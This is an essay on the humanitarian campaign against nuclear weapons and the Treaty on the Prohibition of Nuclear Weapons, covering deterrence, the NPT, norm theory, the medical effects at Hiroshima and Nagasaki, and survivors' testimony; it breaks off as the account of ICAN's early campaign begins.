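# The Humanitarian Reframing of Nuclear Weapons and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

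## Nuclear deterrence, disarmament law and what it means to reframe a weapon

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Governments adopted it at the United Nations in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has done so. These are the United States, Russia and China, France and the United Kingdom in western Europe, India and Pakistan in South Asia, Israel, and North Korea.

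The treaty grew out of a dispute over how to talk about nuclear weapons. For most of the nuclear age, governments discussed them as instruments of security and asked whether they kept the peace. From about 2010, a group of states without nuclear weapons pushed to discuss what a nuclear explosion does to people and whether anyone could help them afterwards. These states worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral body that promotes the laws of war, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organisations. When the treaty's first review conference closed on 4 December 2026, no nuclear-armed state had joined. How far such an argument can get without the governments that hold the weapons also matters for other dangers, including catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

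### Deterrence and the protection of allies

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Suppose a government expects to gain G by attacking a rival, and estimates that the rival will retaliate with nuclear weapons with probability p, causing damage C. The government holds back if p × C is larger than G. Because C is so large, p can be far below one and still deter an attack. Much of nuclear strategy consists of keeping p from falling too low, through submarines that would survive a first strike, crews on permanent alert, and declarations of resolve.

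The United States also makes the threat on behalf of its allies. Japan and most NATO members are allied states, meaning they have no nuclear weapons of their own and rely on an ally's. Strategists call this arrangement extended deterrence, and its weak point is p. An adversary may well believe that Washington would retaliate for the loss of an American city, but doubt that it would risk one to defend Tallinn. So the United States backs its promise with troops, joint exercises and, in several European countries, American nuclear bombs. An allied government that joined a treaty against nuclear threats would be renouncing a threat that another country makes on its behalf.

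It is hard to establish whether deterrence has prevented nuclear war since 1945, since nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb. John Borrie, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), was sceptical. In *Viewing Nuclear Weapons through a Humanitarian Lens* (2013), a paper from just before the first intergovernmental conference on the subject, he complained of a "paucity of solid evidence" for the view of nuclear weapons as enforcers of peace. Evidence that deterrence played no part is just as scarce.

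### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Disarmament law starts from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

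The NPT is a bargain between unequal parties. All parties except the five nuclear-weapon states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and the commitment in Article VI, under which every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the parties review the treaty's operation every five years.

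Article VI sets no deadline and no ceiling on arsenals. The same sentence also mentions a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", so a government that wants to delay can argue that nuclear disarmament belongs with the disarmament of all other weapons. Lawyers disagree about what the article requires, and *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* calls the nature and exact scope of the duty uncertain. The International Court of Justice read it more strictly in a 1996 advisory opinion, which does not bind states. The judges held unanimously that states must bring negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them. They also found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but they could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence with a state's survival at stake, which is the case for which governments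 say they keep the weapons.

The states without nuclear weapons lost some of their leverage in 1995, when the parties to the NPT made it permanent. They could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five nuclear-weapon states did not disarm. In 2013 Borrie described "considerable frustration" among the non-nuclear states and cited analysts who thought the existing regime suited the states with nuclear weapons and infantilised everyone else.

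### Why horror does not refute deterrence

A full account of what nuclear weapons do is not enough to condemn them. The possessors accepted such an account decades before the TPNW. The NPT's opening words, in UNODA's text of the treaty, invoke "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". In the inequality above, that devastation is C. Worse consequences make the threat more effective, so both supporters and opponents of deterrence can use a photograph of a burned child as evidence.

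John Duncan, a British disarmament diplomat, objected in a 2010 blog post that Borrie quotes that "there is no read across" from earlier bans on landmines and cluster munitions (bombs or shells that scatter many small explosives), because nuclear deterrence exists so that nobody ever uses the weapons. Armies regularly used landmines and cluster munitions, and defended them with claims that outsiders could check, for example about how reliably the small explosives detonated or whether mines were a military necessity. Borrie recounts how field researchers, doctors and mine-clearers collected evidence that some of these claims were wrong. Evidence about Hiroshima doesn't refute the case for deterrence in the same way, because a government that relies on deterrence already claims that its weapons are terrible and will go unused for that reason.

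A humanitarian argument therefore has to ask what happens if the nuclear threat fails, and who could help the victims, instead of whether the threat keeps the peace. Slade, Tickner and Wynn-Pope (2015), in *Protecting humanity from the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons*, focus on the second question, arguing that the world's inability to meet victims' needs, together with the scale of the harm, pushes policymakers to look for new approaches. The change also alters who counts as an expert, because relief agencies have an authority on burn beds and the evacuation of an irradiated city that strategists lack.

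The new question exposes the cumulative risk of deterrence failing, which the old one hides. Deterrence makes nuclear war unlikely but not impossible, and even a small annual risk accumulates. If the chance of failure were one per cent a year, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 per cent. Borrie's paper makes the point without numbers, noting that a detonation could have very great consequences, however unlikely it is.

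A government deciding whether to disarm has to compare the danger of nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons to the danger of large conventional wars in a world without them. The humanitarian evidence shows how bad a nuclear detonation would be, but not how likely either kind of war is. Someone can therefore accept all of it and still oppose a ban. Heather Williams, a nuclear policy analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, took this position during the dispute over the ban. Her *Why a Nuclear Weapons Ban is Unethical (For Now)* proposed that NATO and the humanitarian camp could agree on the consequences of use and on states' legitimate security concerns.

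### Frames, norms and stigma

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that determines which questions, facts and speakers people consider relevant. Much of the writing on the TPNW draws on a 1998 model of how norms spread by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who give the example of campaigns against "female circumcision". These won little support because many societies approve of male circumcision. Campaigners won far more support when they called the same practice "mutilation" and presented it as a form of violence against women.

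A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, for instance "a civilised state does not use poison gas". A norm can exist even when states break it, and one sign of this is that offenders feel a need to explain themselves, as the United States did in the 1990s when it defended keeping landmines in Korea. Stigmatisation goes with norms and makes possessing or using a weapon a mark of disgrace, whether or not the possessor has accepted a ban. Austria's president said at a UN meeting in September 2013, "Nuclear weapons should be stigmatised, banned and eliminated before they abolish us" (Johnson 2014, *Rebecca Johnson on using humanitarian principles to push for nuclear disarmament*).

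Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages:

- **Emergence.** Committed individuals and organisations, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states. This can be slow. Twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848.
- **Cascade.** Past a tipping point other states follow quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, conformity with their peers or esteem. Some 48 more countries adopted women's suffrage in the two decades after 1930.
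- **Internalisation.** The norm becomes so ordinary that people stop debating it. Few now argue about whether medics in war deserve protection.

Nothing guarantees that a norm will get through all three stages, and many fail at the start. The model offers two rough tests for the tipping point, and they give opposite results for nuclear weapons. The first is whether about a third of all states have adopted the norm, since cascades rarely begin before then. Support for a landmine ban reached that level in May 1997, and by December more than 120 states had signed the treaty. The TPNW, with over 70 members, has also passed that threshold. The second test is whether the norm has the support of "critical states", those without which it cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain, both landmine producers, backed the landmine ban in mid-1997. For a norm against possessing nuclear weapons, the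 critical states are those that possess them, and none has joined the TPNW.

A new norm can succeed despite great-power resistance. Petrova, who studied the landmine and cluster munition treaties, found that both led many states to adopt the new norms quickly, despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China. She argues that such opposition can sometimes even help new norms spread. But those bans could save lives in the many countries that adopted them, whereas a nuclear ban removes no warheads if only states without nuclear weapons observe it.

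Sikkink and another political scientist, Margaret Keck, argued that international campaigns do best on two kinds of issue. The first is legal equality of opportunity. The second, which is the relevant one for nuclear weapons, is bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially where a short causal chain links someone's act to the injury. They thought this pattern helped explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while a temperance movement with many of the same members did not. Richard Price, a historian of the ban on chemical weapons, doubts that the nature of the harm has much effect on which campaigns succeed, because gas is no more terrible than several weapons that remain legal.

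Nuclear weapons fit Keck and Sikkink's description very well when the act in question is detonation, because the causal chain to a burned schoolchild is very short. They fit rather badly when the act is possession, which leads to the same harm only through a crisis, a failure of deterrence and a decision to fire. Because the TPNW bans possession, its supporters had to extend the revulsion people feel at the use of nuclear weapons to their possession, for example on a submarine on patrol.

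### Two theories of how disarmament happens

The dispute over the treaty reflects two accounts of why a state would ever give up its nuclear weapons. *On Theories of Change* (Williams, 2026) compares the assumptions behind each. The study was published by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Williams is highly critical of both accounts, even though she wrote the study partly to provide the US government's side of a history told mostly by the treaty's supporters.

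The nuclear-weapon states and their allies favour the step-by-step approach. On this view, states hold nuclear weapons because they need to deter, so they will cut their arsenals when that need shrinks. Relations between the major powers would improve first, and each government would then reassess what forces it requires. Governments would exchange information, negotiate limits that inspectors can verify, and carry them out. Related agreements, such as a ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of bomb material, would help. *After Oslo* (Borrie and Caughley, 2013) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states criticised the humanitarian effort as a distraction from this "practical step-by-step approach".

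Williams credits the approach with most of the roughly 90 per cent fall in the world's nuclear forces since the Cold War, and the reductions did come in periods of détente. But she finds no account of how states would get from low numbers to zero, and remarks that the last weapon will probably be the hardest to eliminate. Despite the approach's name, total elimination would require a sudden transformation of world politics, perhaps after a major war. The theory also treats deterrence as the main reason for possession, although armies may want a nuclear weapon for a specific job, such as destroying a deeply buried bunker, and rarely give up a useful weapon before they have a substitute. Finally, it assumes that nuclear powers want to reach zero and are waiting for better conditions, but their own actions help create those conditions. A nuclear power that invades its neighbour, for example,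 worsens the conditions that all states need for further disarmament.

The TPNW rests on a different theory, delegitimisation, which means making a weapon unacceptable to own. It starts with the public and with states that have no nuclear weapons. Its best-known statement is Borrie's *Humanitarian reframing of nuclear weapons and the logic of a ban* (2014). In the passages that Williams quotes, reframing works by "exposing dissonance between the claims of states and their actual behavior", and some governments have gone from "lamenting their disempowerment" to considering what they can do themselves. Borrie's 2013 paper explains where the dissonance comes from. Governments that call themselves humanitarian powers, including France and Britain, found it awkward to defend landmines and cluster munitions once they had acknowledged the evidence of harm. Each new finding prompted sharper questions,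 which created demand for more research. As the stigma grew, governments "gathered the courage" to ban the weapons, and the bans increased the stigma further.

Williams doubts three assumptions behind this argument. One is that law drives disarmament, for which she sees little evidence in nuclear history. She notes that even the model treaties are under strain. By her count, six countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine convention, citing Europe's worsening security. Borrie might answer that, in his account, law follows a change in opinion. But the withdrawals weaken that account just as much, because nuclear weapons exist to deter dangerous neighbours, and a stigma that fails when a neighbour becomes dangerous is of little use against them.

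She also questions whether campaigners and non-nuclear states can move the possessors at all. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped bring the treaty about, conceded that it cannot eliminate a single weapon while the possessors stay out, but he argued that it creates a legal basis for elimination and a path for them to take when they are ready. Ruzicka goes further in *The next great hope*, arguing from the realist tradition, which explains international politics by power, that the humanitarian approach brings morality and law to a political problem. Considine, by contrast, argues that delegitimising possession would take a stronger challenge to the institutions of nuclear governance than the treaty's supporters have been willing to make.

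Williams also questions whether other nuclear-armed states would follow if a few disarmed. Public shame works through newspapers, elections and a government's wish to look decent, so it puts the most pressure on democracies. If it succeeded in London and Paris but failed in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang, authoritarian states would be left with the weapons. Kmentt replies that this imbalance is not specific to nuclear weapons, since democracies also argue more intensely about human rights. He expects and hopes that they will discuss nuclear weapons openly, and he thinks change is more likely to come from such debates than from closed political systems. His reply supports the campaign's right to argue, but it leaves open what a British or French government should do about Russia's arsenal once it has been persuaded.

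## 1945 to 2006: what the bombs did to people, and how survivors' testimony was used

Most of what doctors know about how nuclear weapons injure people comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States bombed the two cities on 6 and 9 August 1945, with explosions equal to 16,000 and 21,000 tonnes of TNT. A joint American and Japanese institute has studied the survivors since 1947, first as the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission and since 1975 as the Radiation Effects Research Foundation. Its figures are the main source for the medical side of the humanitarian argument, though some are lower than campaigners' language suggests.

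### Heat, blast and fire

The bombs exploded about 600 metres above Hiroshima and 500 metres above Nagasaki. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *A Brief Description* (2014) estimates that half of the energy went into blast, 35 per cent into heat and 15 per cent into radiation. The flash came first, and within 0.3 seconds the surface of the fireball was at about 7,000°C. The ground directly below reached 3,000 to 4,000°C. In both cities the heat fatally burned unshielded people within about 1.2 kilometres, and in Hiroshima it burned bare skin up to 3.5 kilometres away. These flash burns caused an estimated 20 to 30 per cent of the deaths.

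The blast travelled the first kilometre in two seconds and the next in two and a half. It wrecked wooden houses out to about two kilometres, burying people under them, and threw debris and broken glass at people outside. Fires then spread through the wreckage, and in Hiroshima they merged into a firestorm. Some people whom walls had shielded from the flash were still alive under collapsed roofs when the fire reached them.

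Nobody knows exactly how many people the bombs killed. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* gives 90,000 to 166,000 deaths in Hiroshima within two to four months, out of some 345,000 people in the city, and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki. The ranges are wide because the bombs destroyed military records and killed entire families, leaving no one to report the deaths, and because nobody knew how many forced labourers were in the cities.

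### Radiation sickness

Some people without a visible wound began to vomit within hours. Radiation does the most harm to cells that divide quickly, such as those in the gut, hair roots and bone marrow. Researchers measure the dose in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. Acute radiation sickness begins at about 1 to 2 Gy. Diarrhoea and hair loss follow the vomiting, and the number of blood cells collapses, so patients bleed and cannot fight infections. A very high dose kills within 10 to 20 days by destroying the gut, while a somewhat lower dose kills within a month or two because the bone marrow fails.

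*Acute Radiation Mortality in a Nuclear War* describes a survey of Japanese-style houses in Hiroshima within about 1.3 kilometres of the explosion. Of the 1,216 people inside them, 451 died on the first day. Another 201, or 26 per cent of those who survived that day, died over the next two months. Burns and injuries contributed to these later deaths, and doctors could not reliably separate the causes.

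The radiation dose halved with roughly every 200 metres from the hypocentre, the point on the ground below the explosion. The table shows the gamma-ray dose to someone standing in the open, using figures from the Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Free-in-air kerma*.

| Distance from hypocentre | Hiroshima | Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 35 Gy | 79 Gy |
| 1.0 km | 3.9 Gy | 7.8 Gy |
| 1.5 km | 0.49 Gy | 0.89 Gy |
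| 2.0 km | 0.071 Gy | 0.13 Gy |
| 2.5 km | 0.012 Gy | 0.021 Gy |

An ordinary wooden house cut these doses by more than half. Neutrons added a smaller dose, which researchers multiply by ten because neutrons do more biological damage. Ozasa, Grant and Kodama (2018), in *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, give a weighted total at one kilometre of about 7 Gy in Hiroshima and 10 Gy in Nagasaki.

Medical care greatly affects who survives radiation exposure. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Acute Death Due to Radiation* cites a UN scientific committee's estimate that the bone marrow dose that kills half of those exposed is about 2.5 Gy with little or no treatment and 5 Gy or more with extensive treatment. By the 200-metre rule, doubling the dose people could survive would have reduced the distance from the hypocentre at which half of them died by about 200 metres. But few patients got proper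 treatment, because the Hiroshima bomb destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals, by the count of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2026).

### Cancer in survivors, and the search for effects in their children

The foundation's main project, the Life Span Study, follows about 94,000 survivors and 27,000 people who were outside the two cities at the time of the bombings. Researchers estimated each survivor's radiation dose from their location, what stood between them and the bomb and, for many, their posture. They tracked deaths through Japan's family registers and cancers through local registries.

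An excess of leukaemia appeared first, about two years after the bombings. It peaked after six to eight years and then fell, according to *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025). Solid cancers, such as those of the lung, breast and stomach, began to rise after about ten years, and that excess has lasted for the rest of the survivors' lives. At a dose of 1 Gy, the risk of dying from leukaemia is four times the normal risk and the risk of dying from a solid cancer is about 50 per cent higher than normal, according to *A restatement of the natural science evidence base*. The excess risk for solid cancers is nearly proportional to dose, so someone who received 0.2 Gy, the average for survivors within about 2.5 kilometres, has a risk of dying from one roughly 10 per cent above normal.

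The Radiation Effects Research Foundation estimates that radiation caused about 1,900 cancers among all survivors through 2000, equal to around one per cent of the number of people who died in the first months. The count excludes leukaemias before 1950 and solid cancers before 1958, and more cancers have appeared since 2000. Even so, heat, blast, fire and acute radiation sickness caused the overwhelming majority of the deaths. Most of the people closest to the explosions, who received the highest doses, died before they could develop cancer.

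The foundation's doses also leave out fallout and other radioactivity that remained on the ground, which it considers minor, though this is still disputed. Ohtaki and colleagues inferred in 2025 that men west of the Hiroshima hypocentre had received about a hundred times the accepted dose from such sources. *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects*, a 2026 commentary on their work, describes the uneven distribution of cancer deaths around the hypocentre as well known but not fully explained.

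Survivors worried most about their children. Radiation clearly harmed those already in the womb. Exposure between the 8th and 25th weeks of pregnancy raised the risk of intellectual disability, and exposure before the 15th week raised the risk of an unusually small head. But researchers have followed about 77,000 children conceived after the bombings, some with exposed parents and some without, and have found no increase in birth defects, cancer, other diseases or deaths that they could link to a parent's dose. IPPNW's 2026 statement cites higher rates of "children born with disabilities" without distinguishing between children exposed in the womb and those conceived later.

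A null result doesn't prove that radiation had no hereditary effect. High doses produce inherited mutations in mice, and the geneticist Hermann Muller predicted early on that any human effect would be too small for the study to detect, according to *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*. The survivors' children are only now reaching the ages at which cancer is common. *Trio Study Using Genome Analysis* describes a study that the Radiation Effects Research Foundation announced in December 2025. It will compare the DNA of mothers, fathers and children, and count new mutations. Every child has 50 to 100 of these anyway, so the researchers will look for a higher average in families with a heavily exposed parent.

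### Censorship, the Lucky Dragon and Nihon Hidankyo

One of the first outside reports on Hiroshima came from Fritz Bilfinger, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), who reached the city at the end of August 1945. He telegraphed that conditions were appalling, most hospitals were in ruins and the bomb's effects were "mysteriously serious". His colleague Marcel Junod used the telegram to get several tonnes of medical supplies from the American forces. On 5 September, within a month of the bombings, the ICRC told national Red Cross societies that it hoped governments would ban the weapon. In 1950 it appealed directly to governments to do so.

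The Japanese press could report fairly freely for about five weeks after the surrender, until the American-led occupation imposed a Press Code on 19 September 1945. The code stayed in force until 1949. *Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, Chugoku Shimbun and the Press Code* (Yabui, 2023) found that censors cut some of the Hiroshima newspaper's articles on the bombing and passed others. Chugoku Shimbun shows from changes to the censors' guidelines that they were especially nervous about long-term health effects. The American government also asked American editors to submit articles about the bomb for review, according to Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki*. Some false reassurance came from ignorance, since nobody yet knew about the cancers. In 1946 Americans could read John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, an account of six survivors that filled an issue of *The New Yorker*, almost three years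 before it came out in Japanese.

Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952, but survivors still received little state help, and most Japanese had never heard a survivor speak. This changed after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. White ash fell on the Lucky Dragon No. 5, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. The men came home with burns and radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. By then inspectors had found radioactive tuna in Japanese markets, so families far from Hiroshima had their own reason to fear the bomb. A petition against nuclear weapons collected more than 30 million signatures.

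The petition's organisers held a world conference in Hiroshima in August 1955, where many attendees heard survivors' accounts for the first time. High school students from Chiba came away asking, "Why have we abandoned these people until now?", Chugoku Shimbun reports. A year later, on 10 August 1956, survivors' groups from across the country founded Nihon Hidankyo, the Japan Confederation of A- and H-Bomb Sufferers Organizations. Its founding declaration promised to "save humanity from its crisis" while "saving ourselves", so the group campaigned for medical care and compensation as well as disarmament. Some members valued the company just as much. Shizuko Abe, interviewed at 97 for Chugoku Shimbun's *Nihon Hidankyo's path to Nobel Peace Prize*, was grateful to have found people "with the same scars".

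Many hibakusha, the Japanese term for the survivors, told nobody about their past. Nihon Hidankyo (2020) lists lost jobs, prejudice and fear for the health of children and grandchildren among their troubles. Employers and life insurers turned some away, and some moved to Tokyo to live anonymously, according to the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, which relayed a 2026 report by the Japanese broadcaster NHK. Families also rejected survivors as marriage partners because they feared deformed children. Research never confirmed that fear, but it kept survivors silent for decades, since speaking in public could damage a daughter's chances of marrying.

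### Setsuko Thurlow's account

Setsuko Thurlow was 13 in August 1945. The army had put her and her classmates to work decoding messages in a wooden building 1.8 kilometres from the hypocentre. As she tells it, she saw a bluish-white flash, felt herself floating and woke in the dark under the collapsed building, unable to move. Girls around her were calling faintly for their mothers and for God. A man she could not see pushed at her shoulder and told her to keep moving and crawl towards the light. By the time she was out, the ruins were on fire, and most of the girls in the room with her burned to death.

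She spent the rest of that day on an army training ground full of dying people, who begged for water. There were no doctors or nurses and no cups or buckets. She and two other girls washed in a stream, tore up their blouses, soaked the cloth and held it to people's mouths. Her sister Ayako and Ayako's four-year-old son, who had been outdoors when the bomb exploded, died over the following days. allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reports that Thurlow told delegates at the TPNW's review conference on 30 November 2026 how the two had begged for water until they died. On other occasions she has described watching soldiers burn the bodies in a ditch and turn them with bamboo poles, and feeling nothing. Her numbness troubled her for years, until she read the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had found the same reaction in other survivors.

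Thurlow would barely register in the statistics. At 1.8 kilometres the gamma-ray dose in the open was about 0.15 Gy, and the building would have cut it by more than half. That is well below the level that causes radiation sickness, and it adds only a few per cent to the risk of cancer. Her classmates are counted in the death toll, but the toll does not record that they were alive and calling out when the fire came, or that children with wet rags tended the injured in place of a hospital. The humanitarian initiative later asked governments who would help the victims of a nuclear explosion, and her account gives a detailed answer based on her own attempt to help.

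Thurlow also names people who died. When she accepted the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize on ICAN's behalf with its director, Beatrice Fihn, she said of Hiroshima's victims, "Each person had a name." But readers cannot learn from a single account how typical it is or how a government could prevent the next war, and all such accounts come from people who survived.

In 1954 she arrived in Virginia to study and told local reporters that she opposed the Bikini test. She received hostile letters, some telling her to go home. She considered keeping quiet but decided against it, and later campaigned from Canada, where she became a social worker.

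### People harmed by nuclear tests

The fallout that hit the Lucky Dragon also reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 150 kilometres from Bikini. Children played in the ash. By the time American ships took the islanders away two days later, many were ill. They suffered burns and lost hair, the children more than the adults, and most of the youngest later developed thyroid growths. American doctors studied the group for decades. The islanders returned in 1957 with the authorities' permission but left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the atoll was safe.

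From 1949, the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, exposing villages downwind to fallout. Doctors secretly monitored the residents at a clinic that officially treated brucellosis, an infection people catch from livestock. Britain tested in Australia from 1952. After a 1953 explosion at Emu Field in South Australia, Aboriginal people reported that a black mist rolled over their camps and made them sick. One of them, Yami Lester, later went blind. In 1985, an Australian royal commission accepted that the mist had occurred, but could not establish that it had caused Lester's blindness. The commission condemned the "ignorance, incompetence and cynicism" of those responsible for Aboriginal people's safety. France conducted 193 tests in Polynesia between 1966 and 1996, and the territory's assembly heard in 2006 that fallout had reached inhabited islands,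 including Tahiti.

Harm from nuclear tests is much harder to prove than harm from the 1945 bombings. The Life Span Study has doses for most of its members, while most test victims have no measured dose and belong to small communities, where a few extra cancers are difficult to distinguish from chance. IPPNW estimates that nuclear tests have caused about one million excess cancer deaths worldwide. Such estimates come from multiplying a tiny added risk by billions of people, not from counting deaths, and Ozasa and colleagues describe the evidence for risk at doses below 0.1 Gy as equivocal. The evidence is far stronger for the Rongelap islanders, whose doses were high and whose injuries doctors recorded at the time. One study of British veterans looked for inherited damage and reported its result in its title, *No evidence of increased mutations in the germline*.

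### The physicians and the World Court

In 1980 two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and the Soviet Yevgeny Chazov, founded IPPNW. It argued from medical practice that where there is no cure, a doctor's duty is prevention. Members described what a single hydrogen bomb would do to their own cities, and compared the number of burn patients with the hospital beds available. They could make this case, as later humanitarian campaigners did, without settling whether deterrence worked. Hibakusha also took part. Dr Hida of Nihon Hidankyo attended IPPNW's 1983 congress in the Netherlands, according to Nihon Hidankyo's *Chronology of HIDANKYO's International Activities*.

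IPPNW won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize. Critics objected that Chazov had once signed a letter denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, and that such a movement could pressure Western governments but hardly Moscow. Soviet and American leaders agreed to large cuts in nuclear weapons soon afterwards, but the doctors' influence is hard to separate from that of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the Soviet Union's economic troubles.

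The physicians then joined lawyers' and peace groups in persuading governments to ask the International Court of Justice whether international law permits nuclear weapons. The World Health Organization asked first, in 1993, but the judges eventually refused to answer because the legality of weapons was outside the organisation's remit. The UN General Assembly sent its own question in 1994. At the hearings in 1995, the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki argued that the use of nuclear weapons was illegal, while Japan's government said that it did not necessarily share their view. Lijon Eknilang, who had been a child on Rongelap in 1954, told the judges about her seven miscarriages.

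In its opinion of July 1996, the Court started from two rules of the laws of war. Armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers, and must not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. The judges thought that nuclear weapons, whose effects cannot be contained in space or time, could hardly be used within these rules. But Britain had argued that a small weapon used against warships at sea, or against troops in a thinly populated area, might kill few civilians. The Court did not accept that such a use would be lawful, but said it lacked the facts to rule it out. It also considered every state's right to survive and the many governments that had long relied on deterrence. For these reasons, it made an exception to its general finding of illegality for cases where a state's survival was at stake.

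The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing both the general finding and the exception, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven opponents voted against it because they considered nuclear weapons illegal in all circumstances, so ten of the fourteen judges supported at least the general finding. Campaigners could quote that finding, while nuclear-armed states could quote the exception. The judges also found, by eleven votes to three, that no treaty or custom banned nuclear weapons comprehensively, so campaigners knew what was missing from the law.

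### Why sixty years of testimony produced no ban

Testimony helped most when the harm was ongoing. Public alarm about fallout contributed to the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up tests in the atmosphere. In Kazakhstan, a mass movement that began in 1989 got the Semipalatinsk test site closed within three years. These campaigns could demand that governments stop tests that were making their own citizens ill, and governments could agree without giving up any warheads. Hibakusha wanted governments to give up the weapons themselves, which had killed nobody in war since 1945 and which those governments credited with keeping the peace.

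Timing and politics also hindered the survivors. Censorship had kept most of them out of public debate until the arms race was well under way. When Hidankyo began, the United States already had several thousand warheads and had promised to defend its allies with them. In the early 1960s the Japanese anti-nuclear movement split over whether to condemn Soviet tests as firmly as American ones. Japan's government, which could have spoken with more authority than any other, relied on American nuclear weapons for protection. It still does, and Japan Today's *Hiroshima urges leaders to abolish nuclear weapons on 81st A-bomb anniversary* (2026) gives this as the reason Japan has not joined the TPNW.

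Survivors could speak at the UN, as Hidankyo's Senji Yamaguchi did in 1982, but they had no say in negotiations. The superpowers negotiated directly with each other over their arsenals, and the main multilateral forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus, so any nuclear-armed member can block a treaty. When governments updated the laws of war in the 1970s, even the ICRC left nuclear weapons out of its drafts to keep the nuclear powers in the negotiations. The campaigners' own plans also depended on the nuclear-armed states. A model convention that IPPNW and its partners drafted in 1997 set out in detail how those states would dismantle their weapons, so it could achieve little until they agreed to take part.

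Testimony may have had more effect on the use of nuclear weapons than on their possession. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that anti-nuclear movements helped build a taboo that made American leaders reluctant to use the bomb, even against enemies that could not retaliate in kind, as in Vietnam. The Norwegian Nobel Committee credited survivors with helping to establish the taboo when it gave Nihon Hidankyo the 2024 Peace Prize. The taboo's effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary caution, because American leaders also worried about how the Soviet Union and China would respond.

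The number of living survivors, or hibakusha, has fallen by about three-quarters since its peak in 1981. Japan's welfare ministry counted 91,105 at the end of March 2026, with an average age of 86.66, according to *Number of Hibakusha Drops to 91,100*. The peak was 372,264, Adnkronos' *Aging of Hibakusha Puts Nihon Hidankyo at Crossroads* reports. Hiroshima has trained about 240 "memory keepers" to learn survivors' stories and tell them in schools. Nihon Hidankyo plans to decide in 2027 whether to hand its work to the survivors' children and other supporters or to dissolve.

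## 2007 to 2012: campaigners and the Red Cross choose a humanitarian argument

In May 2005 the parties to the NPT ended their five-yearly review conference without agreeing on anything of substance. Ron McCoy, a retired Malaysian obstetrician who was co-president of IPPNW, responded by proposing a campaign modelled on the one against landmines. IPPNW's Australian branch launched it as ICAN in Melbourne on 23 April 2007. A week later the mayor of Hiroshima launched it internationally at an NPT meeting in Vienna.

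### The landmine precedent

Before 1995 no government had a policy of banning landmines, yet the treaty against them followed within three years. The Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another* gives an account by Steve Goose, a co-founder of the landmine campaign. Private groups began the campaign in 1992 by drawing attention to the casualties, more than 20,000 people killed or injured each year. They brought in the ICRC and UN agencies, and spoke every day with a core group of sympathetic governments, which Goose calls "conspiring". The same kind of alliance won a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. It campaigned under a slogan against weapons "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", so a government that defended them had to explain why the harm was acceptable.

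Norway had led the talks on cluster munitions. In *Disarmament*, a speech to ambassadors and security experts in Oslo on 1 February 2010, its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the experience applied to nuclear weapons (Støre, 2010). He cited tests by Norwegian military researchers and evidence from the 2006 war in Lebanon, which had shown that cluster munitions failed to explode at least ten times as often as their makers claimed. Governments that wanted a ban then went ahead without the rest. Large producers stayed out, but Støre said the stigma had made using the weapons politically risky for them too. Industry representatives reported that the world market had basically collapsed.

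Støre admitted there were "critical differences" between these weapons and nuclear ones. One obvious difference is that nuclear-armed states build warheads for themselves and have no customers to lose. But he believed the same procedure would work, and that it was possible for governments to develop norms against using nuclear weapons and "even to outlaw them, without a consensus decision". He expected such norms to apply everywhere eventually.

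### From a convention to a ban

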